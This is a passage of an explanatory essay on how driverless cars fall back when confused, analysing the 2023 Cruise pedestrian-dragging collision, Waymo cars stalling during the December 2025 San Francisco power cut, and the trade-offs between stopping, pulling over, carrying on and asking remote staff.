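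The fallback requires less of a car as the car loses capabilities, so a car in state 5 does not have to find a space at the kerb. But the list covers only faults in the car's equipment, and a car can misread the street while all its equipment is working.

### The collision of 2 October 2023

This happened to a Cruise car at about 9.30 one evening, at the corner of Fifth and Market Streets. The company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities commission, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

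The Cruise car, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman stepped onto the crossing on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

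| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the woman; the Cruise car was travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.3 | The car classified her correctly as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | It began to brake and steer right, because something was in its way |
| 0 | It hit her at 18.6 mph |
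| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | It stopped |
| 1.83 | It set off again |
| 8.8 | It stopped for good |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her only if it had commanded braking at the moment she landed. It thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman is more critical of the car. The car had been tracking her for more than half a minute, and it more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane because it predicted she would be out of the way in time. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but its planning software considered only whether either would cross the car's own path.

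According to both analyses, an alert human driver who felt an impact would have stayed put and found out what it was.

### Why the car set off again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car still or pulled it over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how serious the collision seemed. Pulling over makes sense after a light scrape with another vehicle, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit again.

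The software worked out where the impact had been from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The woman was so close to the car that its bodywork hid most of her from the lidar (laser distance sensors), which detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, recorded a side impact, and chose to pull over.

Even then the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the position as a stopping place. The car drove on, dragging the woman underneath it about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

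The car's failure to keep recognising her as a person did not affect this decision, because when choosing a response to a collision, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Cruise had given the car this cautious default for the type of object it hit, but no cautious default for the location of the impact.

Exponent found no failed sensor and no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The fallback ran as designed, but it relied on a misreading of the street. That misreading could not put the car into a degraded state, because nothing had broken.

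The car stopped dragging the woman because her body resisted its movement, which made one front wheel spin and the left rear wheel turn out of step with the others. The software classified the mismatch as a malfunction, entered a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact and stopped the car. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The check worked because it relied on wheel measurements rather than the car's perception of the street. Nuclear engineers recommend this kind of diversity, but here it was partly luck, since the software never detected that somebody was trapped, even though a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

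Human backup was also available, but the car did not wait for it. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then began pulling over. Staff at a remote assistance centre in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman thinks a car should wait briefly for remote staff after any collision it detects. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have been reacting to public anger about earlier incidents when its stranded cars blocked streets.

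### The recall

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had not disclosed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video, but that poor internet connections had probably disrupted playback in three meetings. Nobody from the company had pointed out the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew of it.

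On 7 November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It said that after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, the software could make the car pull over when it should stay still. The company said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, noted in the *ODI Resume* (2025) closing its investigation that Cruise had by then ceased operations, so there is no long record of how the update performed in driverless service.

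The update corrected how the cars respond when they misread one kind of collision. Koopman proposes a broader rule, that a car should not move until it has established where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone who might be underneath it. The rule applies Saltzer and Schroeder's default to movement, since the car stays still unless it has grounds to move. It would also leave more cars standing in traffic after minor bumps, and two years later stationary robotaxis caused considerable trouble in San Francisco.

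### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and to many traffic lights. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that crossing is the safest choice. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and says they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

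This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and they waited in the road for answers. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Other accounts describe more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo had only about 3,000 cars in the country, so the 1,500 figure more likely counts stoppages, with some cars stopping several times.

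The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and emergency workers moved at least two of them. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. There may have been other cases, because San Francisco told the utilities commission that its records could not give a complete view.

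Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Stopping to request help in an uncertain situation was defensible for each car, but the harm came from so many cars doing it at once.

### When every car asks at once

One remote operator can support many cars if the cars need help at different times. Waymo employed 70 remote operators for its 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

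An example with invented numbers shows how a power cut upsets this arrangement. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, at unrelated times. That makes about 17 requests a minute, and a team that can answer 30 a minute will rarely keep a car waiting. Then the lights go out, and each car asks once for every ten minutes it spends driving. Requests arrive at 100 a minute and a queue forms. It stops growing only when so many cars are stuck that the rest send no more requests than the team can answer:

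cars still driving = requests answered per minute × minutes of driving between requests

This gives 30 × 10 = 300 moving cars. The other 700 are stopped in the road, each for about 23 minutes. If the company doubled its team, 400 would still be stuck. But if the cars asked for help a quarter as often, they would send at most 25 requests a minute, and the original team could keep up. In a citywide emergency, reducing the cars' need for help can therefore keep more of them moving than adding helpers would.

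The problem is worse on real streets than in this example, because stopped cars hold up others. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Remote staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

The power cut was a common-cause failure because it both created unusual conditions at junctions across the city and overloaded the people who were supposed to help with them. The next backup, a telephone line on which emergency workers could ask Waymo to move a car, also failed. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's emergency dispatchers called the line 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold.

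Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage knocked out mobile networks. More remote staff would not help a car that cannot reach them. Waymo blames the backlog and does not mention lost connections, so it is unclear how much the lost connections contributed.

### What Waymo and the state changed

As the power cut continued, Waymo suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It then updated the whole fleet's software so that cars receive information about regional power cuts and can more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. The company also said it had improved staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

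Outsiders cannot easily judge whether this is enough. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives would not say how many extra staff the company had hired or how long its cars had blocked traffic. The fire and emergency departments had recommended feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into the cars' software, but the representatives did not commit to doing so.

A state law, AB 1777, required companies to staff a telephone line from 1 July 2026 on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. This addresses the 53-minute wait, but the fire department's deputy chief of operations told the hearing that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car, and firefighters then have to move it themselves. As KQED describes it, the rule covers calls from emergency workers but not the queue of requests from the cars.

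### Stop, carry on or ask

Each possible response to confusion relies on something that the same emergency may remove:

| Response | What it relies on | A case where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Nobody urgently needing to get past | Stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance |
| Pull over | Knowing what is around and under the car | The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian |
| Carry on, with or without stricter limits | Recognising where it is safe to drive | Waymo cars entered closed roadworks |
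| Ask a person | A free person and a working connection | Waymo's remote staff fell behind |

Pulling over also needs power. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some of Waymo's electric cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations. A car that waits in a jam until its battery is empty can no longer pull over, much as a train that brakes repeatedly on a long descent can use up the air its brakes need.

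Carrying on at reduced ability is the most attractive choice at a junction where the traffic lights are out. A car that treats the junction as a four-way stop loses some time, but it can cross without the lights or a remote worker's help, so a thousand cars can do this at once without overloading the remote workers. Waymo's update moves its cars in this direction by giving them more grounds to cross without asking a remote worker.

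The danger is that a car will keep driving where it should stop. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, after earlier corrective measures had failed to prevent such incidents (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Another car had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site. It also paused freeway trips in its other markets. The ban was the second halt to its California freeway service that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). There is no evidence that the changes made after the power cut caused these incidents.

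Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports the opposite problem a week later. Several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, and Waymo suspended its service in the city. Stopping at a flood is probably right for the car and its passengers. But unless the cars get better at telling floods from roadworks, making them readier to stop will cause more jams like this one, and making them readier to go will put more cars in roadworks.

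Waymo says its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. If so, these failures are exceptions in a service much safer than ordinary driving. But that record comes mostly from days when the lights and telephones worked. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the company can handle an earthquake, which could damage the roads, put out the lights and cut off the remote staff at once.

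The harm from stopping also depends on how many other cars have stopped. One stationary taxi delays the drivers behind it by a minute or two, but a few dozen can block fire engines from a district. Because stops that are safe individually may be unsafe together, the company also needs a fallback for the whole fleet, such as taking cars off the road when a power cut begins, before they stall.

A time limit on requests for help would make each car less dependent on remote staff. If nobody answered within, say, 30 seconds, the car would do whatever was safest without an answer. At a junction where the traffic lights had failed, that would usually mean taking its turn, crossing slowly and parking in the next clear space. After a collision, it would mean staying where it was until somebody had looked underneath.
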